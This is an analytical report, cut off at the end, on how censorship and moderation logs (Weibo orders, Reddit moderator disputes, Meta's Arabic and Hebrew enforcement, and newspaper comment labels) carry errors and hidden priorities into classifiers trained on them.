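In *Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012) looked for individual words that made deletion more likely. They collected 56 million messages from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, checked 1.3 million of them, and found that just over 16 per cent were gone. The rate was unusually high for messages containing certain political terms. It also varied by region, reaching 53 per cent for messages from Tibet, compared with 12 per cent for those from Beijing.

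These figures are harder to interpret than the experiment's because users delete their own messages and sites remove spam, so a missing message isn't always a censored one. Censors may have been stricter with messages from Tibet, or people there may have written more about subjects that censors removed everywhere. Whatever the cause, a classifier could pick up the regional difference from names or phrasing, as in the example of two moderation teams handling different dialects.

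### Orders from Weibo's managers

A former employee of Weibo's censorship department gave several hundred pages of internal documents to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation. According to CPJ's *The business of censorship*, the documents contain most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014, and each covers a 10-hour day shift or a 14-hour night shift. Weibo's parent company, Sina, would not verify them. CPJ calls the documents logs, but the entries it describes are instructions to staff and don't record what happened to each post.

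| Date of entry | Event | What staff were to leave alone | What staff were to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2011 | Clash between street vendors and security guards in Guangzhou | Official reports, praise for the police, calls for peace, requests for emergency help | Incitement, and claims that the government had fired first or that a pregnant woman had died |
| 18 July 2011 | Attack on a police station in Hotan, Xinjiang | Reposts of official news | Posts blaming ethnic policy or the police |
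| 3 January 2013 | Alteration of an editorial in the newspaper Southern Weekly | Ordinary mentions and ordinary negative posts | Attacks on the provincial propaganda chief and calls for him to resign |

The January 2013 order supports King and colleagues' reading because it explicitly told staff to leave ordinary criticism alone. Another entry four days later singled out calls for protest and extreme attacks on the Party and its leaders, and added "Do not overkill."

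The Guangzhou order is harder to reconcile with the results of King and colleagues. It seems to concern the Zengcheng riots, which they list among the most heavily censored events of 2011. They found that censors removed supportive posts about such events as readily as critical ones, yet Weibo's managers told staff not to delete praise for the police. The 2013 study excluded short-message services such as Weibo, so the sites it covered may have followed different orders. Staff may also have deleted more than their managers wanted.

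The documents also show that staff could take milder steps than deleting a post. They could block people from sharing it or hide it from everyone except its author. CPJ found that managers didn't order staff to hide a post if blocking sharing was enough. A researcher who checks only whether posts are still online will count a post that nobody can share as uncensored, so deletion studies may overstate how freely criticism circulates.

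### The state, the company and the staff

A government relations specialist at Sina usually received the orders from various agencies and passed them to the department's managers. The managers then decided on the details, taking the company's competitors into account. On 4 January 2013, during the Southern Weekly dispute, they told staff not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a rival service.

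Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, annotated leaked Weibo documents and found that the company disobeyed 16 per cent of government directives. He attributes the disobedience to Weibo's concern about censoring more strictly than Tencent. The figure counts directives, not posts, so it doesn't mean that 16 per cent of the posts the state wanted removed stayed up. The state may have tolerated some of the criticism that survived, as King and colleagues argue, but Miller's finding suggests that Weibo may also have kept some of it online against the state's wishes because users wanted to read it.

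Censors' workload and personal choices also affected which posts were deleted. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026) profiles Eric Liu, who joined Weibo's censorship department in 2011. Each censor handled an average of 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. After a deadly train crash near Wenzhou that July, his team could not keep up with the posts its orders covered. He later let through some posts that he knew broke the rules. A study of Weibo, described in a Quartz article quoted by China Digital Times, found that deletions dipped at around 7 p.m. and again early in the morning. Quartz attributed the dips to censors' breaks, though people may also have been posting less.

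Suppose a ministry orders Weibo to remove every post about a protest. Managers don't want to drive users to Tencent, so they tell staff to remove only the 75 per cent of posts that have spread most widely, and the staff find and remove 80 per cent of those. The log will show that Weibo removed 60 per cent of the posts. It would show the same figure if the ministry had wanted only 60 per cent removed and everyone had followed orders, so a developer could not tell from the log how much the state, the company and the staff each affected the rate.

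The influence of a post's author may also matter. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked censorship documents and official ones to study which users social media companies reported to the government. They concluded that such controls often depend more on who is posting than on what they write. Reporting a user is different from deleting a post, but if the same concern affects deletions, a classifier reading only the text would also miss the effect of the author's following.

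### Penalties for leaving posts up

The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Felix Wu have written about collateral censorship, which can occur when a state holds one party, such as a website, responsible for what another party says. The website gains little from any single post but faces a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one. It may therefore remove lawful posts whose authors would have accepted the risk. Collateral censorship is one possible cause of collateral suppression.

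A site does better to remove a post whenever pF is greater than b, where p is the probability that the post is forbidden, F is the penalty for leaving up a forbidden post, and b is the post's value to the site. If the penalty is 200 times the value of a post, the site should remove anything with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being forbidden. About 199 in every 200 posts just above that threshold would be harmless. A classifier trained on the site's removals would learn the same low threshold, even though the log doesn't include the penalty.

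Chinese platforms had good reason to fear penalties. The authorities closed Fanfou, an early rival of Weibo, for 16 months after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang. Yi-Ling Liu writes that platforms often removed material in advance because they didn't know exactly what was forbidden. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found tabloid gossip and other apparently harmless material among removed posts on WeChat, a messaging service. An official campaign against rumours may explain some of those removals. Citizen Lab also warns that its sample was not random.

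The 2014 experiment gives more systematic evidence that incentives affect censorship. Government-run sites held the largest share of posts for review, followed by state-owned companies and then private companies. King and colleagues explain that an employee of a government site could lose their job immediately for failing to stop collective action, while a private site had a commercial reason to publish as much as it could. In the simplest case of collateral censorship, a company is penalized only for removing too little. Weibo could also lose users to Tencent by removing too much, and the order not to "overkill" suggests that its managers knew this.

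### What never appears among the deletions

In the 2014 experiment, 63 per cent of the posts that sites held for review never appeared online. These made up about a quarter of all the posts submitted. A platform's internal log might include them, but researchers who collect deletions from outside miss them because they can only start from published posts.

Most of this evidence also dates from 2011 to 2014, when the censors' orders were already changing. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives and found that the propaganda authorities had gradually begun to ban fewer reports and guide more. Those directives concerned news coverage, but orders to social media companies could change in the same way. If they did, a model trained on earlier deletions would keep enforcing outdated priorities.

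Neither a platform's log nor an outside collection contains the posts people were afraid to write. King and colleagues expected that arrests, threats and the resulting self-censorship were the most important things missing from their 2013 data. They also expected that the missing discussions were probably those of most interest to the government. If everyone were too afraid to write about a subject, censors would have nothing to delete, and a classifier trained on their decisions would have no examples of it.

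## Disagreement, error and unequal removal on open platforms

Researchers who study Chinese censorship mostly work from posts that have disappeared. Moderation can be studied more directly on Reddit, an American site divided into thousands of forums called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run most subreddits, and some publish their moderation logs. These logs show whether a second moderator reversed the first one's decision, which can't be learned from a missing post. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) used such logs to measure disagreement. They studied moderators' decisions and how well existing language models predict them, but did not train a chatbot on the logs.

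### How often moderators overrule one another

The researchers collected five years of approvals and removals from 24 subreddits. They stopped at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in case language models changed how people moderated afterwards. The logs contain 4.3 million actions on about 3.7 million comments. Bots made up 67 of the 850 moderators and took 44 per cent of the actions.

A case is disputed when two or more moderators took opposite actions on it. Alipour and colleagues report that about one case in seven was disputed, but they get this figure by dividing 578,251 by the total number of actions, and it isn't clear whether the 578,251 are comments or actions. If they are comments, nearly 16 per cent of all comments were disputed, but if they are actions, the share is less than 8 per cent, because every dispute involves at least two actions.

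Neither figure measures how often two moderators would agree if they judged the same comment independently. There were only about 570,000 more actions than comments, so more than four in five comments must have received exactly one action. A moderator has to act if they disagree with a colleague's removal, but has little reason to if they agree. Another moderator probably never checked most of the "undisputed" decisions in the log.

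Bots were involved in 46 per cent of disputed cases. Alipour and colleagues sorted disputes by who acted first and who acted last, and found that 87 per cent began with a bot and ended with a human. This figure makes sense as a share of the disputes that involved a bot. They describe it as a share of all disputes, which is impossible if the other 54 per cent involved only humans. In 93 per cent of the bot-to-human sequences, a human approved the comment immediately after the bot removed it.

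Many of the bots' mistakes came from keyword filters. One filter that enforced a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". Another treated "europoor" as racism and removed a European's joke about their own body fat. A developer who collected every comment that had ever been removed would train on these mistakes too. If the 87 per cent figure refers to disputes involving a bot, humans had already restored the comment in about 81 per cent of those disputes.

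Using only the last action on each comment would fix most of this, and Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as correct throughout. That assumption is reasonable when a person corrects a keyword filter, but weaker when two people disagree. In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions by human moderators, the person who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the person who made it. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among volunteers whose start dates span more than a decade, and a senior moderator may prevail through authority as well as judgment.

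A developer could instead drop disputed cases from the training set, but that would remove some of the examples a model most needs. Among comments with a usable reason, trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of disputed cases and 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Comments about suicide made up 1.5 per cent of disputed cases and almost none of the rest. The remaining data would contain a larger share of formatting violations and spam, which moderators seldom disagree about. It would also still include every bot mistake that no human had noticed.

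### Removals that had little to do with the comment

Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, about 16 per cent, came with a reason the researchers could interpret. Those reasons included "high report count", which records how many users complained but not what they complained about.

Almost 40 per cent of the comments in the log were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the Mill Street moderators took down the thread about the tenants' meeting, a reply asking "What time does it start?" would be logged as a removal. Thread removals would harm a classifier mainly because they fall unevenly across subjects. Moderators are more likely to close heated discussions, so the classifier would learn to associate the subjects of those discussions with removal, even in polite comments. Alipour and colleagues excluded comments logged through thread reviews when they analysed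 moderators' reasons. A developer could do the same if the log distinguishes decisions about threads from decisions about comments.

Moderators make some bulk removals because they fear Reddit's intervention. In one subreddit, a bot announced that moderators were filtering all comments by default because of the "aggressiveness and unpredictability" of Anti-Evil Operations, an account that Reddit staff use to enforce the site's rules. In extreme cases, its interventions can lead Reddit to close a subreddit or replace its moderators. The volunteers who filtered all comments were in much the same position as the Chinese websites that removed lawful posts to avoid a penalty, and their moderation log would also contain many harmless comments marked as removed.

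### How far the text predicts the decision

To find out how much of a decision a model could learn from the comment alone, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final approvals and removals. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on four-fifths of the sample and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until they had tested every case. They then gave each case a score:

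score = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

The first term uses the probability that the model gave to the actual decision after reading the comment. The second uses the probability before reading it, which was one half in this sample. A positive score means the text helped the model predict the decision, and a negative score means the text misled it. After a dispute among themselves, moderators removed a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" Its score was −2.4, which means the model gave removal a probability of only about 9 per cent.

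Disputes among humans were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, and about as hard as undisputed decisions involving a bot. Disputes involving a bot were easier to predict, probably because many of them were obvious mistakes by a filter.

The researchers also asked six general-purpose language models to decide the same cases, giving them each comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and weights approvals and removals equally. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

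| Kind of case | Range of macro-F1 across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Alipour and colleagues emphasise the gap between disputed and undisputed cases, but the low scores in both seem at least as important. Even when no human had disagreed, a model that had read the rules and the comment did only a little better than chance. Local custom accounts for some of the low scores. In disputed cases, Llama 70B, the best model overall, had about a 46 per cent chance of matching a particular moderator in a typical hard-to-predict subreddit and a 60 per cent chance in a typical easy one.

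Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently difficult and that better models may not help much. Their tests don't quite establish this, because the models couldn't see the surrounding thread or the author's history, as moderators could. The six models also included small ones such as GPT-5 Mini, and developers have since released much stronger models. A newer model with the full thread might do considerably better.

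These 24 subreddits are also unusual because they chose to publish their logs, and most of them, including r/conspiracy and r/socialism, discuss politics or other controversial subjects. Disputes might be rarer in a forum about gardening and more common in communities whose moderators don't expect outsiders to read the log.

### Equal rates can hide unequal mistakes

Disagreement between moderators is one sign that a log contains errors. Another is that some groups of users lose more posts than others, but a difference in removal rates isn't enough to show that moderators treat one group worse. If v is the share of a group's posts that break the written policy, the group's removal rate is

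v × (share of violating posts removed) + (1 − v) × (share of permitted posts removed)

Here are two invented groups with 1,000 posts each and the same removal rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the policy | 200 | 50 |
| Violating posts removed | 160 | 40 |
| Permitted posts | 800 | 950 |
| Permitted posts removed | 40 | 160 |
| Total removed | 200 | 200 |

Moderators wrongly remove 5 per cent of group A's permitted posts and 17 per cent of group B's. The effect on a classifier trained on these decisions depends on which posts were wrongly removed. If group B's 160 wrongful removals are spread evenly over its permitted posts, those posts will score about 0.17, and a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 will leave them all up. If all 160 are among 200 posts about surgery, those 200 posts will score 0.8 and the classifier will remove them all.

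Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, found a pattern of this kind, although they relied on users' own reports. They asked 909 American adults whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content for reasons they disagreed with. Of transgender respondents, 46 per cent said yes, compared with 26 per cent of cisgender respondents. Conservatives also reported removals more often than political moderates (34 per cent compared with 25 per cent). Black and white respondents did not differ significantly in content removals, but 16 per cent of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10 per cent of white respondents.

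In a second survey, 207 people who were transgender, Black or conservative described what sites had removed. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants described material that a site had removed as "adult" even though it followed the site's rules, compared with two of the 70 conservatives. Some had posted about gender-affirming surgery, which Facebook's policy explicitly allowed people to show, and one had posted videos of cats. Fourteen conservatives had posted claims that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about Covid-19, compared with two transgender participants. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

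Transgender and conservative users both reported unusually many removals, but the conservatives' posts had more often broken the rules. A classifier trained on the conservatives' removals would therefore mostly learn the written policy. One trained on the transgender users' removals could learn to label a photograph of a surgical scar as pornography, a case of collateral suppression.

Haimson and colleagues could not see the removed posts or confirm that the removals had happened, so they relied on participants' descriptions to judge whether the posts broke the rules. The survey question also left out removals that users accepted as fair. All four researchers describe themselves as politically liberal, which matters because they decided which posts were misinformation or hate speech. The survey is good evidence that the groups lose different kinds of material, but it can't be used to calculate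 a reliable error rate for either group.

For *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) had direct access to millions of posts from a social network for neighbours. She compared posts describing experiences of racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both users and moderation algorithms were more likely to try to suppress the posts about discrimination. The algorithms included five in wide use at major platforms, some of them built on large language models.

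Both sets of posts were negative, so a negative tone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some accounts of racism quote a slur or accuse an identifiable neighbour, so some of the flags may have been justified under a platform's rules. But rewording the guidelines made people less likely to silence such posts, even though the posts were no different, so at least some of the flags depended on how people understood the rules.

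User flags also affect which posts moderators review, so flags could raise a classifier's removal score for posts about racism, as the filter did for posts about rent, even if the moderators were even-handed.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

A platform can review its own records in more detail than outsiders can. Meta paid the consultancy BSR to review how it had enforced its rules during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR interviewed Meta employees and affected users, and studied internal data and individual cases. The review, published in 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. It also found that Meta had missed more violations in Hebrew.

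Much of the difference came from how Meta looked for violations. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. At the peak, cases rose as much as tenfold. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta meant to favour either side. The heavier enforcement in Arabic was still a hidden priority, since no written rule called for it.

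Other differences came from the written policy. Meta prohibits praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which includes organisations that the US government designates as terrorist. One of these is Hamas, which also governed Gaza. The policy made no exception for praising a listed organisation's work as a government, so Palestinians could break it with kinds of political comment that others were free to post. A classifier that learned to remove those comments would be applying the policy correctly, so preventing the removals would require changing the policy rather than cleaning the labels.

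One mistake at Meta shows how a block list can suppress speech it was not meant to cover. A contractor's employee took terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added the hashtag #AlAqsa to Meta's block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results. People had been using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, where Israeli police had entered during prayers.

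Like a bare removal rate, BSR's evidence lacks a baseline, because nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts had broken the rules. BSR could identify wrongful removals but couldn't calculate what the removal rates should have been. Its comparison of the two languages adjusts for the number of users but not for how often they broke the rules.

The review is more directly relevant to training than the surveys, because Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on human reviewers' decisions. BSR thought the classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because some reviewers lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge it and their errors carried into the training data. This is an informed judgment that BSR did not test by retraining a classifier. It is about how moderation records affect classifiers and provides no evidence about chatbots.

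The missed violations in Hebrew would distort a training set in the opposite direction. According to Alipour and colleagues, Meta reported in 2020 that automated tools found about 95 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. In a language without such tools, many violations would never reach a moderator. If a developer labelled every post left up as acceptable, a model could learn to help with incitement in Hebrew while refusing harmless requests in Arabic.

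BSR recommended that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect and consider a separate classifier for each dialect. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out 10 of the 21 recommendations and parts of four others, rejected one, and was still reviewing the other six. More than three years later, Meta was still reporting on its progress in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025*.

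### What platforms disclose about their decisions

Far more moderation records are public in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for most decisions to remove or restrict content, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. Each statement gives the grounds for the decision, the type of content and whether the platform used automation. The database leaves out the posts, so a developer could not train a text classifier on it alone. Platforms choose the category for each of their decisions. If one platform files insults under hate speech and another files them under a general breach of its terms, the two will appear to have different priorities even if they removed the same posts.

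The statements record what platforms did and don't show how often they were wrong. Meta said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals it made the month before might have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day, so this estimate implies hundreds of thousands of wrong labels daily. Meta published the estimate while announcing that it would relax its enforcement, which gave it a reason to stress wrongful removals.

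Errors at that rate would mostly average out in training if they were spread evenly across all kinds of posts, but the reports from transgender and Palestinian users suggest they aren't. A single company-wide figure can't show which subjects or languages have error rates far above the average.

### When the moderator is also a model

Meta has since moved much of this work to AI. In March 2026 it announced that it was introducing more advanced moderation systems. By June it was using AI for half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company wanted AI to take over more than 90 per cent of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

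Some of the people involved think this has gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). A former Meta trainer had already argued in September that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

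Meta rejected the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations. The first figure is relative, so if human reviewers were wrong in 10 per cent of decisions, the AI would be wrong in 8.7 per cent.

Both accounts could be true. For example, 80 per cent of decisions might concern posts in English, and humans might make mistakes in 10 per cent of decisions in every language. An AI system with an error rate of 7 per cent in English and 15.5 per cent in other languages would still make 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. In its reply, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, Meta doesn't break down the results by language or explain who judged which decisions were mistakes. If the test used human reviewers' judgments as the standard, a system could score well by reproducing their shared errors.

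The change also affects anyone who later trains a model on Meta's records, because more of the labels will come from another model. The new model could reproduce the tendencies of both the labeling model and the reviewers whose decisions shaped that labeling model.

Fewer human reviewers would also make the AI's mistakes harder to find. On Reddit, researchers could identify the bots' errors mainly because people had reversed them. If a system wrongly removes 100 posts and reviewers restore 60, the log will contain 60 disputes and 40 undisputed errors. If the company halves the number of reviewers and they restore only 30, the log will contain 30 disputes and 70 undisputed errors. A developer who judged label quality by the dispute rate would conclude that the labels had improved.

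## Experiments with classifiers trained on moderators' decisions

Researchers can test whether a model picks up moderators' unwritten habits by training a classifier on the moderators' removals and examining what it learned. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) did this for 97 Reddit communities in *Decoding the Rule Book*. Their classifiers predict removals and don't answer requests, so the experiment covers only what a classifier learns from moderation logs.

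### Removals from 97 subreddits

The removed comments came from an existing dataset, whose creators recorded comments as they were posted between May 2016 and March 2017 and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They collected about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. Kim and colleagues added comments that had stayed up, so that removals made up half of each subreddit's data. The median subreddit had about 18,000 comments.

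The researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model released in 2018, and tested it on 100 comments. For comparison, they asked ChatGPT to judge the same comments. The table gives two measures. F1 combines the share of removed comments that a model catches with the share of its removals that are correct. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random removed comment a higher score than a random comment that stayed up, so guessing would score 0.5.

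| Model | What it had to go on | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The subreddit's own removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT | Removals pooled from 60 subreddits | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name and rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | Only that the comment was on Reddit | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Past removals contained information that ChatGPT could not get from a subreddit's name or rules. The F1 scores understate the difference, because a program that marked every comment for removal would score 0.67 on a sample in which half the comments had been removed. The pooled classifier did worse than the separate ones because subreddits have different standards. For example, phrases typical of unsolicited advice scored much lower in one subreddit than in others, probably because people went there for advice.

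It's surprising that the rules didn't help. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises the most common violations, such as insults and spam, and that the rules don't show how moderators handle the rest. The prompts may also be partly responsible, because Kim and colleagues asked in one whether moderators would delete the comment and in the other whether the rules prohibited it, and moderators don't always delete what the rules prohibit. The rules may also have changed since 2016. Kim and colleagues don't name the version of ChatGPT they used, and current models are much stronger. However, the more recent models that Alipour and colleagues tested on Reddit also did only a little better than chance when given the rules.

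The gap was largest in r/fantasyfootball, a forum for people who manage imaginary teams of real American football players. The classifier trained on the forum's removals had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.32 for ChatGPT given only the forum's name and 0.48 for ChatGPT given its name and rules.

### How the model scores a phrase

An ordinary BERT classifier scores a whole comment without showing which words produced the score. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained a version called a partial-attention transformer, which can score short phrases.

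During training, a program picks a random run of words from each comment and splits the comment in two. One part is the run itself, and the other is the rest of the comment with a placeholder where the run had been. BERT reads each part separately and gives it one score for removal and one for survival. If d is the removal score minus the survival score, the predicted probability that moderators removed the whole comment is

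σ(d₁ + d₂)

where σ is the same function that turns reward scores into probabilities in RLHF. Training then moves this probability towards the moderators' actual decision.

The model always processes the two parts separately, and the split falls in a different place each time, so it has to learn how much evidence each fragment provides on its own. After training, the researchers can enter a single phrase and read off σ(d). For example, in the comment "You asked a stupid question", if "a stupid question" had a d of 2 and the rest had a d of −0.5, the whole comment would have an 82 per cent chance of removal and the phrase alone would score 0.88.

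With comments split in two, the model's F1 was 0.80, almost the same as ordinary BERT's. When the researchers averaged its scores for every run of three words, F1 fell to 0.69, but AUC was still 0.83. Much of what the classifiers had learned was therefore about very short fragments.

Kim and colleagues then collected phrases of up to nine words and scored each one with the models for 60 subreddits. These are some of the phrases whose scores differed most:

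| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Asian man" | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Some of these scores have an innocent explanation. Moderators of a forum about video games have good reason to remove arguments about Trump, and users of r/politics often called each other Russian spies. "Asian man" is more worrying, because it describes a person and breaks no obvious rule. Moderators may have removed comments containing it because they were racist or off-topic, but the classifier learned to predict removal from the phrase itself. If it then removed a harmless comment about an Asian man, that would be collateral suppression. Kim and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't mean moderators deleted comments just because they contained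 the phrase.

The dates of the comments may also have affected the scores. The surviving comments came from October and November 2016, while the removed ones covered almost a year. Comments about a news story from January 2017 would therefore appear only among the removals, and the classifier could learn to associate the story's vocabulary with removal. The difference in dates probably lowered the score for "Trump", since the surviving comments date from the weeks around his election, but it may have raised the scores of other words.

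In r/fantasyfootball, the phrases associated with removal included "thinking about starting" and "should I use", which people write when they want advice about their own team. Moderators may have been enforcing the subreddit's rule against separate threads about a user's own team. But the rule is about threads, and someone who read it wouldn't necessarily expect moderators to remove comments. The data don't show which threads the comments were in.

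A better candidate for a hidden priority comes from r/Games, where the names of some games and companies had high scores. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. They suspect the moderators thought these comments added nothing to the discussion. An outsider would not expect these removals from a rule about civility or one about low-quality comments.

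### Comments about moderators

The word "mod", short for moderator, had an average score of 0.68 and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To find out whether the classifiers flagged only criticism of moderators or any mention of them, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that used the word without criticising anyone. Of the 60 classifiers, 16 marked all 50 for removal.

To test whether the artificial comments had simply sounded odd, the researchers also checked the real ones. In 16 per cent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 per cent of the comments in the data that mentioned a "mod". The classifiers had therefore learned a real pattern, but they applied it to comments that the moderators might well have left up.

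However, the 90 per cent figure comes from a sample in which half the comments had been removed. On Reddit, moderators remove about 5 per cent. Balancing the sample multiplies the odds of removal by 19, so a rate of 90 per cent in the sample corresponds to about 32 per cent on a subreddit where moderators remove the usual 5 per cent.

If moderators remove 5 per cent of comments, a classifier can be 95 per cent accurate by removing nothing, so developers often balance the training data to include equal numbers of removed and kept comments. But balancing makes it much more likely that the classifier will always remove a kind of comment that moderators only sometimes remove. If moderators remove one in ten comments of some kind, the balanced sample will show a removal rate of about 68 per cent for that kind. A classifier that can't tell which of those comments moderators removed will remove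 all of them at a cut-off of 0.5. It will do the same with every kind of comment that moderators remove more often than average. A developer can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 0.95.

### What newspapers' labels recorded

Earlier experiments with newspaper comments had raised doubts about moderators' labels. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, trained classifiers on 1.45 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports site whose moderators had rejected about a third of them. The site occasionally told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events, so a comment that was acceptable one week could be rejected the next.

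To see how the classifiers would perform in normal times, the researchers had five people re-moderate 1,500 comments. The rejection rate fell from 29 to 22 per cent. Although the best classifier was trained only on the original decisions, it predicted the new ones better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.80 for the originals.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the lower rejection rate to the absence of strict periods. Unlike the original labels, each new label was the majority verdict of five people. Any two of them agreed on only 81 per cent of comments on average, so some of the improvement in AUC may have come from removing individual slips. This would fit the prediction that random errors mostly average out in training, since the classifier's outputs matched careful judgments better than they matched decisions like those it was trained on.

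Gazzetta's moderators also seem to have responded to more than a comment's text. *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings* (2017), a follow-up on the same data, found that a classifier predicted their decisions better when it was also given each comment's author.

*Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, 2020) examines two Croatian newspapers, 24sata and Večernji List, and the Estonian weekly Eesti Ekspress. All three blocked a growing share of comments over the years. The number of comments didn't explain the increase, so the researchers think the newspapers had become stricter. A classifier trained on 24sata's decisions from 2019 matched 80 per cent of that year's decisions but only 72 per cent of those from 2016.

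Such a decline can occur even if moderators' policy and standards stay the same. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained classifiers on four-month blocks of comments from a German newspaper and tested them on other blocks. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later comments. Performance was especially poor after the Covid-19 pandemic made new words such as "lockdown" common in the comments. Shekhar and colleagues accept that new topics and commenters' attempts to avoid detection may also have contributed to their result.

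Shekhar and colleagues also sent 24sata's moderators about 350 comments for which the classifier's prediction differed from the original decision. Of the 244 comments they had previously blocked, the moderators now allowed 120. They blocked the other 124 again, but cited a different rule for 81 of them. They also blocked 19 of the 101 comments they had previously allowed. The results suggest that a recorded reason can be even less stable than the decision it explains. They don't show that half of all blocks were mistakes, because the decisions in this sample were probably more doubtful than most.

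Many of the blocks had little to do with safety. About half of those in 24sata's training data fell under a rule that covered advertising, spam and off-topic comments. In a simple word-counting classifier, the strongest signs of a blocked comment were web addresses and sums of money, and insults ranked lower. At Večernji List, more than half of the blocked comments in the training data broke a rule against using several accounts, so their wording could be harmless.

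The newspapers also applied similar rules very differently. Both Croatian papers had a rule against threats, but 24sata's moderators cited it for only 20 of the roughly 50,000 blocked comments in its training data, while Večernji List's moderators cited theirs for about 6,500 of 43,000. A developer who merged the two logs by matching rule names would combine two different standards.

Shekhar and colleagues concluded that carefully prepared datasets might be better for training than moderators' decisions. *Not All Comments Are Equal*, a later paper on a Croatian newspaper, kept the moderators' labels but gave the classifier information about each comment's topic. This improved its predictions, because the content of rule-breaking comments differed between sections.

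### Describing an item or judging it

Labels made specifically for training can introduce a different error. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people report more violations when asked only whether an item has a prohibited feature than when asked whether it breaks the rule. To see how much this matters, they trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's decisions about the rule.

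The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often mistook innocent items for violations. On average, using the wrong kind of label did as much damage as adding random errors to 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, switching to judgments about the rule improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1 per cent. However, the results for comments varied between training runs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in every test.

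People who described features may have labelled items differently because they didn't know what the labels were for. The researchers told another group the purpose, such as checking whether comments were respectful. The gap remained, and for comments the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

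This favours moderation logs, because a moderator decides whether a comment should go, whereas the crowd workers who rated comments for Perspective only described how toxic they were. Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective as an example of a system that uses factual labels for a decision about rules. But a log has this advantage only where somebody judged the comment individually, not where a keyword filter removed it or it disappeared with a whole thread.

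### Classifiers that disagree despite identical training data

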